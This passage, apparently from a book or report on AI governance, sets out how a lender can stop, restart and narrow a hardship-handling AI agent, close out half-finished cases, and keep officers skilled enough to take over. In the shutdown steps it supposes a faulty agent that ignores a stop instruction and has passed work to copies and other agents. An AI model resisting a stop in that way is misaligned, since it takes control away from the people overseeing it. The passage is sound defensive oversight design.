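Stopping an agent should be easier than starting it. Any hardship officer on duty should be able to stop the lender's agent without asking a manager, because the officer has seen the problem and the manager may be unavailable. Restarting it should require approval from the accountable person named in the register and a second person who does not benefit from the agent's savings. The restart rule is stricter because a mistaken restart could repeat the harm, while a mistaken stop causes some hours of delay. Shajari similarly suggests that demotion may be faster than promotion, with a waiting period to keep the agent from switching back and forth.

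Officers will use this power to stop the agent only if they face no penalty for it. If the lender counts each stop against an officer's targets, officers will wait until they are certain something is wrong, and by then the agent may have sent hundreds of letters.

Automatic stops are faster still, and *The Digital Apprentice* relies on them for demotion. However, an outsider who wanted to disrupt the lender could trigger them deliberately by submitting dozens of strange notices to make the agent look unreliable. An automatic trigger should therefore narrow the agent's permission at first, for example by holding refusals for an hour, and alert a person who can decide whether to stop everything.

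A regulator can also end an agent's permission by law, as the DMV did, and a supplier can end it in practice by retiring the model. The lender should plan for both, since neither is likely to wait until the lender's officers are ready.

### Closing work in progress

An agent that stops suddenly may leave cases in a worse state than if it had finished them. Suppose the lender's agent has changed a borrower's contract but not yet told the borrower. If it stops there, the borrower may go on paying the old amount or may take out another loan to do so. The lender needs a procedure for the cases in hand:

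1. **Cut off access.** The lender cancels the agent's credentials instead of instructing it to stop, because a faulty agent may ignore the instruction. It does the same for any copies, scheduled tasks and other agents to which the first one has passed work.
2. **Hold whatever has not taken effect.** Letters stay in the queue, and earlier approvals lapse, as in the example of versions 41 and 42.
3. **Finish or reverse half-completed cases.** An officer decides which is better for each borrower, starting with those whose repayments are due soonest.
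4. **Recheck past decisions.** Officers go back to the last date on which the lender has good evidence that the agent was working properly.

The last step, rechecking refusals, can be by far the largest. If the agent passed its test cases on Monday and failed them on Thursday, officers have about three days of refusals to recheck, or 180 at 60 a day. If the lender tests only once a quarter, they could have almost 4,000 to recheck.

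How to stop an agent safely depends on the service. A driverless car that stops in a freeway lane creates a danger, so it needs somewhere to pull over. An agent on a trading desk can cancel its outstanding orders, but someone must still manage the shares it has already bought.

### Keeping people able to take over

Withdrawing permission is practical only if the service can continue without the agent. Suppose the lender has reduced its hardship team to eight officers, who each have six productive hours a day and take 30 minutes to decide a notice from scratch. They can decide 96 notices a day, but 400 arrive. If the agent stays off and the officers take notices in order, notices arriving from about the fifth working day onward will miss the 21-day limit. A manager who knows this will be very reluctant to stop the agent, even with good reason.

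Narrowing the agent's role is often more practical than stopping it. If the agent can still summarise files reliably, and its summaries cut an officer's time to ten minutes per notice, the eight officers can decide 288 notices a day and twelve could decide all 400. Relying on the summaries would be a mistake if the fault lay in how the agent reads files. The lender could also bring in staff from other teams if it trains them in advance.

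A service needs enough officers, and they must still have the skill to do the work without the agent. In 2025 researchers in Poland studied experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Working without it, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the decline. The US Federal Aviation Administration raised the same concern in 2013, when it urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because constant use of automated systems does not maintain their manual skills.

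The agent takes the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to the lender's officers. A new officer may therefore never decide a simple notice alone, and so may never learn what a normal one looks like. To prevent this, the lender could give officers a random 5% of notices to decide without seeing the agent's answer. At 20 notices a day, this would take ten hours of officers' time. It would also give the lender the unaided human decisions it needs for a fair comparison with the agent.

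Twice a year, the lender could test the whole arrangement by switching the agent off for a day without warning the team, then counting how many notices the officers decided and how many they got wrong. If the officers could not cope, the lender would have lost its fallback and should narrow the agent's permission until they could.
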